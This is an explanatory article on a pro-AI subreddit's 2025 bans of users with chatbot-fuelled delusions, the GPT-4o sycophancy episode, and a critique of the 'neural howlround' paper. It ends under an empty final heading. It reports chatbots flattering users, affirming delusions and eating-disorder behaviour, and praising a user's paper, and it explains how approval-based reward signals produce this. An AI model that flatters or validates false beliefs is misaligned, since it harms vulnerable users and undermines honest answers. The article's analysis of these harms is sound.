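# The r/accelerate bans over chatbot-fueled delusions, 2025

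## The forum and the first reports of chatbot delusions

In late May 2025, a moderator of r/accelerate, a Reddit forum for people who want artificial intelligence (AI) to advance faster, announced bans on over 100 users who claimed they had made a great discovery, created a god or become one by talking with chatbots. 404 Media's *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions* spread the news beyond Reddit in early June. The episode became an early reference point in the debate over "AI psychosis", an informal name for delusions or psychosis that appear or worsen in connection with chatbot use.

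### A forum for people who want AI sooner

Reddit is a collection of subreddits, forums that each deal with one subject. Volunteer moderators run them and can remove posts and ban users, but only in their own forum. According to Latin Times (2025), r/accelerate began as a pro-AI, pro-singularity alternative to the more skeptical r/singularity and r/futurology. It exists because some enthusiasts thought r/singularity was no longer a forum for enthusiasts. The singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and technical change becomes too fast to foresee.

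Accelerationists, meaning here people who want AI development to go faster, call those who urge caution "decels". The term is short for "decelerationists", and Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* suggests that it is also a play on "incel". Notifier's *Subreddits Similar To*, a directory of subreddits, includes a blurb that opens "No decels or neutrals allowed" and offers a pro-singularity, pro-AI alternative to r/singularity, r/futurology and two other forums that had become "overpopulated". The directory gives no forum name beside the blurb, but the wording is so close to the Latin Times description that the blurb probably belongs to r/accelerate, or to an offshoot that copied it.

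The forum's founding date and its size in mid-2025 are unclear. The size matters because a hundred bans would be 10% of a forum with a thousand members but only 0.1% of one with a hundred thousand.

The warning was surprising because it came from an accelerationist forum. Truthdig reports that accelerationists tend to regard talk of AI's dangers as unscientific and too pessimistic. Moderators who turn away critics of AI also have no obvious reason to invent a harm that AI does. This is good reason to think the moderators were sincere, but much weaker evidence that they were right about the cause or scale of what they saw. They had to keep the forum readable, and Latin Times presents the posts as a threat to the integrity of the space. A forum that looks forward to godlike machines is also a natural place for people who believe they have just built one to say so, so its moderators may have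 met far more such users than most of Reddit did.

### Delusion, psychosis and flattery

Psychiatrists use "delusion" more strictly than most people do. The review *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* quotes the definition in the DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, which describes delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". Someone who posts that ChatGPT has helped him unify physics may be mistaken, overexcited or joking. His belief is a delusion only if he keeps believing it despite strong evidence against it, and a single forum post can rarely show that.

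The manual lists ten themes of delusions, including grandiosity. A grandiose delusion is about the person's own special power, knowledge or mission. The claims that the r/accelerate moderator described would all fit that theme if the people making them could not be argued out of them. Psychosis is a broader term for a loss of contact with reality, which may include delusions, hallucinations and disordered thought. Someone can have a delusion without hearing voices or writing incoherently, and several psychiatrists have objected to the name "AI psychosis" because the reported cases center on delusions rather than hallucinations or disordered thought.

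Sycophancy is the suspected link between the chatbot and the belief. ChatGPT and similar chatbots use large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from large amounts of text to continue or answer text. A sycophantic model agrees with or flatters its user even when this makes its answers less accurate. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes how such a model can exploit quirks in the people who rate its answers, making the answers look preferable without improving them. Sycophancy is called "glazing" in slang, hence the moderator's phrase "ego-reinforcing glazing-machines".

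A chatbot can learn to flatter users without anyone programming it to. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company, which makes ChatGPT, shapes a model's behavior. Engineers take a model that has already learned from a mass of text and fine-tune it on ideal answers written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model responds to prompts, a set of reward signals scores the responses, and the engineers adjust the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe, and others measure whether users like it. The model's resulting behavior depends on which signals the engineers choose and how heavily they weight each one.

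Suppose a user asks a chatbot for its opinion of his new theory of gravity. He gives a thumbs-up to an answer that calls it a striking insight and a thumbs-down to one that points out an error in the second line. His ratings push the model slightly toward praise, whether or not the theory is any good. A strong signal for correctness can outweigh that push. If that signal is weak, or if approval counts for too much, many such ratings make the model more likely to agree with everyone, including users who never rated an answer. People with delusions are among the worst judges of these answers because they will reward the ones that agree with them.

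### Østergaard's question in 2023

In August 2023, almost two years before the bans, the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard published an editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* asking whether chatbots could generate delusions in people prone to psychosis. Østergaard heads a research unit on affective disorders at Aarhus University Hospital in Denmark. In Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, he calls the idea a "gut feeling" that came from trying ChatGPT himself.

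As Dolan (2025) summarizes his argument in *ChatGPT psychosis?*, Østergaard noted that chatting with a chatbot feels like talking to someone, yet the user knows it is a machine. He thought that the strain of holding both ideas at once could set off psychosis in people already disposed to it, and that the danger grew when the chatbot went along with far-fetched ideas. EnterpriseAM's *The dark side of AI flattery* notes that he pointed to earlier cases of people who became delusional after online conversations with other people who affirmed their beliefs. He expected chatbots to increase the risk.

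Østergaard illustrated the point with invented examples. In one, a user believes a foreign intelligence agency is spying on him through the chatbot. In another, a user believes he and ChatGPT have devised a plan to save the planet's climate, a belief similar to the "incredible discovery" that r/accelerate's moderators read about in 2025.

The editorial proposed a hypothesis about people prone to psychosis, not users in general, and cited no verified cases. A criminal case from the same year offered some support. British prosecutors suggested that a companion chatbot on the app Replika had encouraged Jaswant Singh Chail, whom police had arrested at Windsor Castle in 2021 with a loaded crossbow and a plan to kill the Queen. But this was a prosecution account of a defendant's motives, not a clinical study, and the editorial drew little notice for most of the next two years. Dolan puts its traffic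 at roughly 100 views a month before a jump to more than 1,300 between May and June 2025.

In August 2025, Østergaard gave sycophancy a larger part in his explanation than he had before. He told Aarhus University that chatbots tuned on user feedback tend to confirm and praise whatever people tell them, while someone developing a delusion needs to be guided back to reality. He was "quite certain" that chatbots were a cause, but called his certainty uninteresting until someone had tested it. His group later searched Danish psychiatric records and found 38 patients whose illness seemed to have worsened because of chatbot use, according to Aarhus University's *New research*.

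### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy became a public issue in the last week of April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and reached all users the next day. By Sunday the company saw a problem, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the worst of the behavior. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

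Users had complained about more than empty compliments. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) mentions reports that the model supported outright delusions. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them. OpenAI acknowledged that the update had made the model validate doubts, fuel anger and urge impulsive actions.

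OpenAI first explained the problem on April 29 in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, saying it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and too little thought to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. In a fuller account on May 2, the company explained that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also said that memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on past conversations, made the effect worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that it did so broadly.

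OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. The automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new model and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it, but a test that counts approval will pass a model that has become better at winning approval. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. The company released it anyway because of the user data, a decision it later called wrong.

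The delusions of that spring can't really be traced to this one update, because the new version was available to everyone for only about three days before the rollback began. OpenAI also wrote that its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", so the tendency existed before the update and presumably remained after the rollback. EnterpriseAM judged in June that little had changed in practice, though it offered no measurements. The April episode is better evidence of a mechanism, since a model used by some 500 million people a week began to flatter them noticeably more after a modest change in how much user approval counted.

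### The Reddit thread and the *Rolling Stone* report

Around the same time, users' families began to describe delusions, a more serious problem than flattery. On r/ChatGPT, a woman started a thread titled "ChatGPT induced psychosis". She wrote that her partner was convinced his ChatGPT "gives him the answers to the universe". In passages quoted in YourTango's *People Are Developing Delusions & 'Psychosis' From Using ChatGPT*, she says that it addressed him as if he were the next Messiah, and that he thought he would probably leave her if she did not start using it too. They had been together for seven years and owned a home.

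The journalist Miles Klee interviewed her for *Rolling Stone*, which published his report on people losing loved ones to "AI-fueled spiritual fantasies" on May 4, 2025. In EnterpriseAM's retelling, her partner started by using ChatGPT to organize his daily schedule, and within weeks he believed he was God. Dolan recounts what appears to be the same couple's story, in which the chatbot gave the man the titles "spiral starchild" and "river walker". If the change took weeks, it must have begun before April 25, nine days before the report came out, which is another reason not to blame the withdrawn update.

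Another woman told Klee that ChatGPT had showered her husband of 17 years with affection, and that he began to talk about a war between light and dark. He also claimed that it had given him blueprints for a teleportation device and access to "ancient archives" about who built the universe. Other interviewees had spouses who thought that the chatbot was alive, or that they had brought it to life and were its "spark bearer". These accounts included all three beliefs that the r/accelerate moderator listed about three weeks later: having made a discovery, created a god or become one.

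These accounts come largely from partners, who saw the change up close but were frightened and, in some cases, losing a relationship. The accounts also change when retold. EnterpriseAM says the belief ruined the Reddit poster's marriage to her husband, but her own post describes a partner who might leave her one day. A partner also can't easily tell whether the heavy chatbot use or the illness came first. People entering a manic episode sleep little, talk a lot and have grand ideas, and a chatbot that answers at any hour suits them well, so heavy use could be an early symptom as much as a cause. Nate Sharadin of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, whose view allows for both, told Klee that people with existing psychological problems now have a conversation partner that is always available and as fluent as a human, with whom to share their delusions.

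The story still spread quickly. Klee later discussed his reporting with the broadcaster KQED, whose introduction describes a pattern in which a person starts chatting, the conversation turns spiritual and the person seems to lose touch with reality. 404 Media also dates the first public attention to this kind of delusion to early May. By the end of that month, the moderators of an AI forum had very likely seen such stories and would have known what to look for in their moderation queue.

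## The bans and the 404 Media report

The moderator announced the bans on or about May 29, 2025. In his June 3 newsletter, *Tens of Thousands of AI Users Now Believe ChatGPT Is God*, the writer Ted Gioia (2025) said the announcement had come "just five days ago". He also said that two days before it, another Reddit user had warned of thousands of people online with "spiritual delusions" about AI. Brown (2025), in *AIs awaken ‘demigods’ (or so they say . . .)*, a Church Times column of June 6, also dates the announcement to May. So the "uptick" the moderator had seen "this month" was in May, the month of the *Rolling Stone* report, although many people read about it in June.

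404 Media covered the story within days. Its report was out by June 6, when Brown quoted it. It was probably out by June 3, because the number in Gioia's headline matches a guess the moderator gave 404 Media.

Brown also quotes a Reddit user who claimed to have found thousands of websites that were obviously products of these delusions. The user also described a friend's wife, a mother of two small children, who believed that her sentient AI would join her in the flesh and that she had been channeling the dead. This user's account may be the warning that Gioia mentions, but Brown gives no name or date for it. If so, "thousands of people" may originally have referred to thousands of websites, and the number of people could be smaller because one person can make many websites.

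### What the moderator said

According to 404 Media, the announcement disclosed that the moderators had already been "quietly banning" people it called "schizoposters". Schizoposting is internet slang for fragmented, conspiratorial posts that read like the product of psychosis. Many people who write them are imitating the symptoms as a joke, but the word now also covers posts by people who are really ill.

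The moderator blamed both the chatbots and their users, calling LLMs "ego-reinforcing glazing-machines" that reinforced people with "unstable and narcissistic personalities". The moderator also said AI was "rizzing them up", slang for charming or seducing them. In this account, the instability comes first and the chatbot makes it worse, which is close to what Østergaard suggested in 2023. The account is muddled as a diagnosis, because narcissism is a personality trait, schizophrenia is a psychotic illness, and a person can have a grandiose delusion without either.

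In a further comment to 404 Media, which Brown reproduces, the moderator criticized the chatbots more strongly, calling it "unsafe and unacceptable" how easily and quickly LLMs told users that they were demigods or had awakened "a demigod AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical system that could do almost any intellectual work a human can. However, a moderator mostly sees what users choose to post, and a pasted chatbot reply rarely shows what the user had been asking for in the hours before.

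The larger of the episode's two figures comes from the same comment. The moderator said that there was "no knowing" how many people were affected, then guessed "at least tens of thousands" based on the numbers on Reddit. The smaller figure, "over 100", is the moderators' own count of bans. The moderator did not explain how to get from one figure to the other, an increase of a hundredfold or more. The guess could be far too low, since many affected people would never post on r/accelerate, or too high if the forum attracted an unusually large share of them.

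### How the story changed as it spread

Almost immediately, Gioia's headline presented the guess of tens of thousands of believers as fact. It also changed what they believed. The moderator had described people whom chatbots flattered into thinking that they were demigods or had awakened one, but in the headline they all believe that ChatGPT is God. Gioia added that quasi-religious posts would fill the entire forum if the moderators did not censor them, which is far more than a hundred bans over an unstated period can support.

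Brown kept the words "I would guess" but opened his column by claiming that ChatGPT "is driving people mad". He also shortened the list of beliefs, keeping those about gods but leaving out the "incredible discovery". People who believed they had made a discovery may well have been the largest group, since far more people think they have a new theory of physics than think they are divine. Leaving them out makes the banned users seem more uniformly ill than the announcement did.

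Latin Times stayed closer to the moderators' account and called the evidence anecdotal. It placed all the bans "in recent weeks", but some could be older, since 404 Media gives a running total of over 100 and, separately, an increase in May. Latin Times also reported that some users claimed to have developed "recursive AI" and that the forum called such people "Neural Howlround" posters, after a self-published paper. The word "recursive" had also appeared in the r/ChatGPT thread about chatbot-induced psychosis, where the original poster wrote that her partner thought he was creating the first truly recursive AI. People who had never met were describing their discoveries in the same vocabulary, which suggests that the moderators were seeing a common pattern rather than unrelated cases.

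Fast Company also covered the bans. *'LLMs are ego-reinforcing glazing-machines'*, Briefly's digest of that article, gives a longer version of the moderator's best-known sentence, in which LLMs reinforce unstable personalities "to convince them" that they have made a discovery or become a god. 404 Media quotes the two halves separately, one about what LLMs do and the other about what the banned users believed. If the moderator wrote the long version, the announcement made a blunter claim about cause than 404 Media's extracts suggest, but the claim may instead be an editing error, introduced when someone joined the halves later. Briefly mentions the lack of proof linking AI with psychosis.

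*One flew over Latent Space*, a newsletter essay published that same month, repeated the story of the bans but doubted the scale of the problem. It pointed out that headlines about AI-induced delusions attract clicks, and that outlets were citing one another to claim that the phenomenon was widespread, which the original reporting had not done. It also asked whether the posts that moderators banned people for were "serious or trolling".

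Other people then used rough numbers like these in their own estimates. In the online discussion *LLM-induced craziness and base rates*, a critic objects to an argument that relied on a news article to put the number of people who believe chatbots are God at 10,000. The critic argues that using so small a figure assumes from the outset that the problem is unimportant. Treating a guess as an established figure can make the problem look either larger or smaller than it is.

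### The case for and against the bans

It is unclear whom the moderators banned, what test they applied, whether anyone could appeal and what happened to the people afterwards. "Over 100" could mean accounts or people. "Quietly" may mean only that the moderators gave no public notice, or that some users never learned why they were banned. Readers can still judge the decision, but mostly by the likely effects of such a ban.

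The moderators' best argument for the bans is that a forum has to be worth reading. Someone who believes he has built a god tends to write long, repeated posts about it, and a chatbot can supply as much text as he wants, which moderators then have to read. *There Has To Be a Lot That We’re Missing* (2023), a study of how Reddit moderators deal with AI-generated content, cites earlier research on the stress and burnout risk of volunteer moderation. Removing each post separately would have been gentler, but the volunteers would have had to keep doing the same work. The penalty was also small, since it applied to one forum.

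A ban also deprives a believer of an audience, and whether that helps depends on how the audience was responding. If other users were applauding him, the ban removed a second source of flattery. If they were pointing out mistakes, it removed some of the few people still arguing with him and left him with a chatbot that would not. r/accelerate probably had both kinds of reader. A banned user may also find other believers elsewhere. *This Spiral-Obsessed AI 'Cult' Spreads Mystical Delusions Through Chatbots* reports on people who share such beliefs, including a man who says he is witnessing "the emergence of sovereign beings". A banned user who finds company like that has a more sympathetic audience than he had on r/accelerate.

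The test for banning someone is a more serious problem. The announcement presented the bans as a judgment about personalities, which volunteers were in no position to make from posts alone. They could not easily tell a delusion from a joke, a role-play or an ordinary bad theory. Someone who is only playing with an idea when a moderator reads their posts can also become delusional later. One Reddit user, quoted in the LessWrong essay discussed below, began by playing with the hypothesis that the chatbot was conscious, asking it leading questions and getting leading answers. About a week after the first conversation, the user had a psychotic episode that lasted a week and a half and ended in a mental health facility.

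A rule against posting chatbot-written revelations would have avoided most of this, because the moderators could have enforced it without deciding whether a poster was ill. They would probably have removed much the same material.

The announcement's language did harm of its own. "Schizoposters" makes a joke of schizophrenia, and anyone starting to doubt his own discovery could expect the forum to see him as one of the "crazy people" if he admitted it. People who have come out of these episodes often describe shame as one of the worst parts. The moderator did warn other members, in their own slang, that chatbots flatter, and members who dismiss AI's critics were more likely to believe this from their own moderator. But the moderator could have given that warning without the insults.

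### LessWrong's rejections and its essay

LessWrong, a discussion site devoted to rational thinking and AI safety, was attracting similar users a few weeks later. In July 2025 Raemon, one of the site's moderators, wrote in his running thread, *Raemon's Shortform*, that 10 to 20 new users a day were submitting posts about an "emergent, recursive process" they had discovered while talking to LLMs. A colleague's table then showed an average closer to eight a day for the previous month, up from less than one a day in earlier periods. Raemon was a little puzzled, since the morning queue felt longer, and thought he might be lumping different kinds of users together. About eight months later he recalled the original figure as 15 to 20.

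The correction also helps in judging r/accelerate's numbers. Moderators who work through a queue every morning can correctly notice a sharp increase and still misjudge its size by a factor of two. Part of the rise at LessWrong also came from chatbots recommending the site. A commenter in Raemon's thread spent 20 minutes asking several chatbots where to publish this sort of material, and all of them suggested LessWrong among other places. Nobody seems to have run the same check for r/accelerate, but if chatbots were recommending it too, its uptick would be weaker evidence of how common the delusions were.

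LessWrong also turned most of these people away, but it gave a different reason. It does not let first-time writers submit any AI-written text, whatever their state of mind. Its *Moderation Log* publishes rejected submissions with a stated ground, such as reliance on an LLM or "Difficult to evaluate, with potential yellow flags". One rejected author proposed a model of time with three dimensions. Another explained that it had all started four weeks earlier with a request for a picture of a toasted sandwich. Readers can use the log to judge whether the moderators were fair, which they can't do with r/accelerate's quiet bans. Mistakes still happen. One user complained that the site had rejected a post as LLM-written when no LLM had touched it, though that error is much less insulting than wrongly judging someone delusional.

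Raemon also asked for a standard post that would talk such users out of their "delusional state", and another member wrote one the same month. *So You Think You’ve Awoken ChatGPT* addresses believers directly and promises not to be cynical or demeaning. It starts by listing experiences the reader may recognize, such as the chatbot choosing a name for itself (often Nova), helping to produce a new framework for AI safety, or telling the user that he is among the first to truly understand.

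The essay then explains why this happens. To predict text well, an LLM has to infer a great deal about the writer from small clues. Training that rewards answers people like then makes it very good at working out what a particular user hopes to hear. Someone who asks leading questions about consciousness unintentionally prompts the model to respond as a newly awakened AI. The author guesses that the model is mirroring the user's mood and has no intention to deceive.

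The essay advises people to stop using the chatbot for the idea, write the idea down in a few sentences without help, and show it to other people. Asking for "brutally honest" criticism doesn't help, because a model that attacks everything is no better a judge than one that praises everything. The essay ends by apologizing to people whose posts the site had rejected and inviting them to try again.

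It is uncertain how well this works. One commenter, who had believed that ChatGPT was truly aware and that their own theory would win rights for machines, credited the essay with saving their life. Another objected that a deluded person would not ask the questions it answers, such as whether translating with an LLM is acceptable. Raemon reported that by early 2026 far fewer such users were arriving, and the queue had filled instead with plausible-looking machine learning experiments that took longer to judge. The essay is unlikely to have caused much of that change, since newcomers had not read it before arriving and the chatbots had also changed.

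### The Human Line support group

Some people who had been through these episodes organized their own support. Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) describes the Human Line, a group of about 200 people that includes former believers and relatives of believers. It began as a handful of people chatting on Reddit. One founder, the Canadian business coach Etienne Brisson, had a relative who was involuntarily hospitalized for three weeks after becoming convinced that ChatGPT was sentient. Brisson searched Reddit for similar stories and wrote to about 25 people in the first week. Around ten answered, and they reported six deaths or hospitalizations. Brisson was looking for bad cases, so the proportion doesn't show how common such outcomes are among chatbot users in general.

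The group later moved to Discord, where members talk in text channels and weekly audio calls. Moderators stress that the group does not replace therapy.

The experience of another founder, Allan Brooks, suggests that losing an audience can help but may not be enough. Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, asked ChatGPT a question about pi in May 2025 and came to believe that he had invented a mathematics that could break encryption. He contacted government authorities in Canada and the United States to warn them, and began to have doubts when nobody responded. He gave up the belief after he took his claims to Google's chatbot, Gemini, which eventually told him they were impossible. He told the US public radio network NPR, in a report carried by Michigan Public, that he had suicidal thoughts afterwards. A forum that bans such a person cannot support them through that period.

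A member called James had spent $900 on a computer to rescue his chatbot from OpenAI and was still trying when he read about Brooks in *The New York Times*. He recognized himself within a few paragraphs. He now values the group for its "friction", meaning disagreement and answers that do not come instantly. An account by someone who had held the same belief got through to him, which a word like "schizoposter" probably would not have done.

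Gathering such people in one place has risks. When someone in Raemon's thread proposed a separate website for people whose chatbot had told them that it needed to talk to its creators, another user warned that they would probably reinforce one another's misunderstandings. In the Human Line, some members who have only recently come out of a delusion still speak of their chatbot with reverence, which upsets those who have lost a spouse or parent to one. The presence of these relatives probably also keeps the group from coming to revere chatbots together. For some people, contact with others may come too late to help much. Dupré's *Meet the Group Breaking People Out of AI Delusions* quotes a description of people so far gone that "they don't need ChatGPT anymore" and see their delusion in everything.

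r/accelerate's moderators could hardly have sent anyone to the Human Line in May 2025, when Brooks's own delusion was only beginning, and the LessWrong essay did not appear until July. They could have suggested a doctor or a trusted friend, and it is unclear whether they did.

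## The paper behind the label "neural howlround"

The subreddit's label for these users came from sound engineering, by way of an unreviewed paper about LLMs. Howlround is a British name for the squeal that occurs when a microphone is too close to its own loudspeaker. The microphone picks up sound from the loudspeaker, and the amplifier sends it back through the loudspeaker to the microphone. Sound that returns louder each time grows to the equipment's maximum volume, even when nobody is speaking, while sound that returns quieter dies away. An engineer can stop the squeal by turning down the volume, moving the microphone or filtering out the pitch that is building up.

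Seth Drake applied the term to LLMs in *'Neural howlround' in large language models*, a 27-page paper he posted on April 7, 2025, to arXiv, a website where researchers share papers without waiting for peer review. He uses the term for a failure in which a few inputs come to dominate a model's responses and the model resists correction. His technical name for this is "recursive internal salience misreinforcement". Salience is the importance the model gives to an idea, and "recursive" means that the result of each step feeds into the next, so an idea that already has too much importance gains more each time the model returns to it.

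In Drake's comparison of howlround with a broader failure, the model is caught in a self-reinforcing loop that it cannot escape. The loop is local, so it distorts some ideas but not the model's whole way of working. It begins when some of the importance weights get stuck too high. After that, the model interprets every new input through the same filter.

### Two ChatGPT sessions

The evidence comes from Drake's own use of ChatGPT. He had a long conversation with it about recursion, warp theory, personhood, volition and the nature of perception. When the conversation reached its maximum length, he copied the text from his browser and uploaded it to a ChatGPT project, a workspace whose chats share files and instructions. He told ChatGPT to use the files as source material and to "build on" the conversations in them. He then opened two new sessions in the project, calling them A and N, and used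 both over the same period.

Session A ignored Drake's first question and carried on with warp field mechanics, a topic from the uploaded conversation. He took this for normal behavior and kept going. After recursion came up, A's sentences got shorter. Later Drake tried to pass a message from N to A through the project's memory. When he asked A to read it, A instead produced a message supposedly from the chatbot in the original conversation, which had ended before A existed. Soon afterwards A began to freeze after an input and stayed frozen until Drake closed the browser window and rejoined.

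Session N ran normally until recursion came up, and then it related almost everything to recursion, at growing length. When Drake changed the subject, it gave short, flat answers, and anything even slightly connected with recursion brought the fixation back. Both sessions recovered at once when he removed the file and the instruction. He suspects that ChatGPT was receiving the instruction with every input, instead of only once at the start, and that this steadily raised the importance of everything in the file.

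The recovery is the most useful observation in the paper, but it has a simpler explanation. ChatGPT was instructed to build on a conversation about recursion, and N kept doing so. Removing the instruction would end that behavior whether or not anything inside the model was stuck. Drake also removed the file and the instruction together, so nobody can tell which mattered. A third session with the file but without the words "build on" would have helped separate their effects.

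A's freezing may have had nothing to do with the model. Drake attributes it to "salience collapse", in which all the options have equal weight and the model cannot select one. But an LLM assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and the software then picks one. If all the probabilities were equal, the software would pick at random and print gibberish without pausing. A chat that works again once the user reopens the window looks more like a fault in the browser or the connection.

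### What the chatbots wrote about themselves

Drake then asked both sessions to analyze what had happened. A's reply compared one kind of failure to a whirlpool and another to an endless hall of mirrors. N's reply, headed "How Neural Howlround Felt", described a feeling of certainty and a mirror maze in which every reflection was the same thought. It also told him "This is why your paper is brilliant" and gave him permission to use its words.

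Drake argues from these accounts that the same thing probably happened in both sessions, since they described their failures in nearly identical language and neither had access to the other's answers. He considers the possibility that ChatGPT simply tends to write this way, but he thinks chance would have produced more varied metaphors.

The sessions were not meaningfully independent, because they ran in the same project with the same user, the same uploaded conversation and presumably the same model. N's account also uses Drake's own term and praises his paper, so N had evidently been given the theory before it wrote the testimony meant to support it. Mirrors are also a common image for recursion. *Recursive Self-Awareness Development*, a user's post on OpenAI's community forum, suggests that an assistant describing its own recursion might compare it to "looking into a mirror" or mention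 a "feedback loop". A model that tends to use a particular metaphor will repeat it across sessions, so Drake's alternative explanation would predict the lack of variety that impressed him.

The supposed message from the earlier chatbot is weak evidence for the same reason. Drake compares it to a person under stress hallucinating a familiar presence to steady themselves. But the uploaded file was full of that chatbot's words, and Drake had just asked A to read a message from another session. Inventing a plausible message in reply to such a request is an ordinary error for a model.

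Drake calls the failures "real and reproducible" but advises against reproducing them on purpose. He warns that doing so might distress an entity capable of introspection, cause "irreversible degradation" or force a full reset of the system. The worry about degradation and resets is misplaced for a chatbot like ChatGPT, where the user can just open a new chat. His advice also discourages the experiments that could show whether he is right.

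### How a chat could feed on itself

An LLM's trained weights are numbers set during training, and they do not change while someone chats with it. A chat changes the context, which is the text the model works from when it produces each reply, including the user's messages, its own earlier replies, and any files or instructions. Drake's "salience weights" would therefore have to be something the model works out from that text. He also names parts such as a "Salience Mapping Network" and an "Entropy Stabilisation Layer", which are not standard components of an LLM.

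A milder loop could still run through the context. Suppose the uploaded file leads N to mention recursion in its first reply. Each later reply then draws on the file and all the replies before it. After 20 turns, much of the recent text is about recursion, and a program built to continue text will tend to produce more of the same. This can happen even if ChatGPT receives the instruction only once, because the replies accumulate. It also explains why changing the subject had only a brief effect on N, since the old text was still in the context, and why removing the file helped.

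*Circular Reasoning* (2026) later measured a tighter version of this loop in reasoning models, LLMs that write out intermediate steps before they answer. Attention is the mechanism that determines how much each earlier piece of text influences the next. In two of these models, DS-Qwen-14B and Qwen3-8B, it fell disproportionately on the most recent text. Once a model had started repeating itself, the recent text consisted entirely of repetition, which made it repeat itself further. When the repetition set in, the model's uncertainty about what to write next dropped almost to zero.

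That is close to the inescapable loop in Drake's definition, and it is based on measurements, whereas Drake relied on a chatbot's description of its feelings. However, *Circular Reasoning* is about models that literally repeat themselves. N kept returning to a favorite subject but could still talk about others, though badly. The milder loop is therefore a plausible account of N, but two uncontrolled sessions can't establish it.

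### The correction formula

Drake's remedy is an "attenuator", which would work somewhat like the sound engineer's filter by turning down whichever idea had become too strong. The model would adjust it continuously as it ran. The basic step is

W_new = W(1 − β)

where W is the idea's current weight and β is the strength of the correction. If W is 0.95 and β is 0.2, the new weight is 0.95 × 0.8, or 0.76, and the idea loses some of its dominance. If β is negative, the bracket is greater than 1 and the weight goes up.

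The formula in the web version of the paper can produce a negative β when the attenuator should be reducing a weight. It uses the function φ(x) = ln(2/x − 2), where ln is the natural logarithm, which is negative for numbers between 0 and 1. At x = 0.95, 2/x − 2 is about 0.105, and its logarithm is about −2.25. Calculating β also requires thresholds, which the paper supplies, and two settings, ρ and γ. With ρ = 10 and γ = 1, values chosen for this example and not taken from Drake, β is about −1.1. The new weight is then 0.95 × 2.1, or about 2, so the dominant idea's weight has roughly doubled.

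As printed, φ is negative for every x between two-thirds and 1, not just at 0.95. It also falls without limit as x approaches 1, the state of near-total certainty that Drake hopes to get a model out of. This may be a misprint. Drake presents a chart as showing the attenuator restoring flexibility at a certainty of about 1.0, so he may have plotted a different formula from the one he printed. But a missing minus sign alone would not explain the problem, because with the same settings, a β of +1.1 would push the weight slightly below zero.

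Drake warns that small changes in the settings can have large effects, and that a high value of one of them could "paradoxically" strengthen the ideas it should suppress. He also concedes that the attenuator "remains a theoretical construct" and needs testing in real systems, although he states in his abstract that it can restore adaptive reasoning even in "locked-in" AI systems. ChatGPT's website doesn't let users adjust the model's internal weights, so he could not have tried the attenuator on A or N, where deleting a file and an instruction was enough to fix the problem.

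Correcting a model while it runs is a reasonable idea, and other researchers have tested a version of it. *Fairness Evaluation and Inference Level Mitigation in LLMs* (2025) addresses social bias, which can persist as a dialogue gets longer. Its method suppresses bias-related activity inside the network before biased text accumulates in the dialogue's memory. On measures of age, gender and appearance bias, the method did better than rewording the prompt, filtering the output or using an existing way of steering the model. These results support the general approach but not Drake's formula, which works differently.

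### Three meanings of "howlround"

Drake used "neural howlround" to describe a model getting stuck, but the moderators applied the term to the people they were banning. There is no clear record of a banned user adopting it, and it is unclear how the moderators came across the paper.

The change of meaning matters because the two problems are nearly opposites. N responded too little to its user and kept returning to recursion when he tried to talk about something else. The moderator who announced the bans complained to 404 Media about LLMs that readily told users they were demigods, which is responding too much to what a user wants to hear. In the moderator's account, the user ends up with the fixed idea. Even if Drake was completely right about N, his paper would not explain what happened to the people the forum banned.

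Another term in the same paper, "salientary overconfidence", comes closer to describing chatbot-fueled delusions. Drake uses it for a chatbot that is told repeatedly that the sky is green and may come to state it with full certainty. The user's claims drive this error, but the theory explains only the chatbot's certainty, not what happens to the person who keeps hearing agreement. N's account mentions people only in passing, when it compares its state to human echo chambers.

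Audrey Watters, in *The Machinery of Feedback*, uses "howlround", a word she took from a commenter, for what happens between a user and a chatbot. The user's own ideas come back "validated, regurgitated, magnified, distorted". She separately mentions the researchers' use of "neural howlround" for a process inside the model. Her meaning fits the audio effect best, because the squeal requires both a microphone and a loudspeaker, and it fits the moderators' complaint better than Drake's does. It also suggests that the loop can be broken if the chatbot flatters less or the user takes the idea to someone else.

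The paper has much in common with the posts that r/accelerate was removing. It dwells on recursion, treats a chatbot's description of its inner life as evidence and reproduces the chatbot's praise for Drake's discovery. Drake also thanks ChatGPT for helping to develop the paper. The timing fits too. *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, an essay about users who believe they have awakened a chatbot, dates the sudden start of these awakenings to the beginning of April 2025, though the users reported them only later. Drake posted his paper on April 7, more than two weeks before the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew, so that update can't explain his earlier sessions with the chatbot.

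These similarities are no basis for judging Drake's state of mind. He did not claim to have created a god or become one. He wrote that he expected and welcomed skepticism, and he thanked Jim Hendler, a professor at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, for his. But a moderator who identified "schizoposters" by their subject and vocabulary could easily have removed his paper too.

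## What later evidence says about the moderators' claims

### How many people are affected

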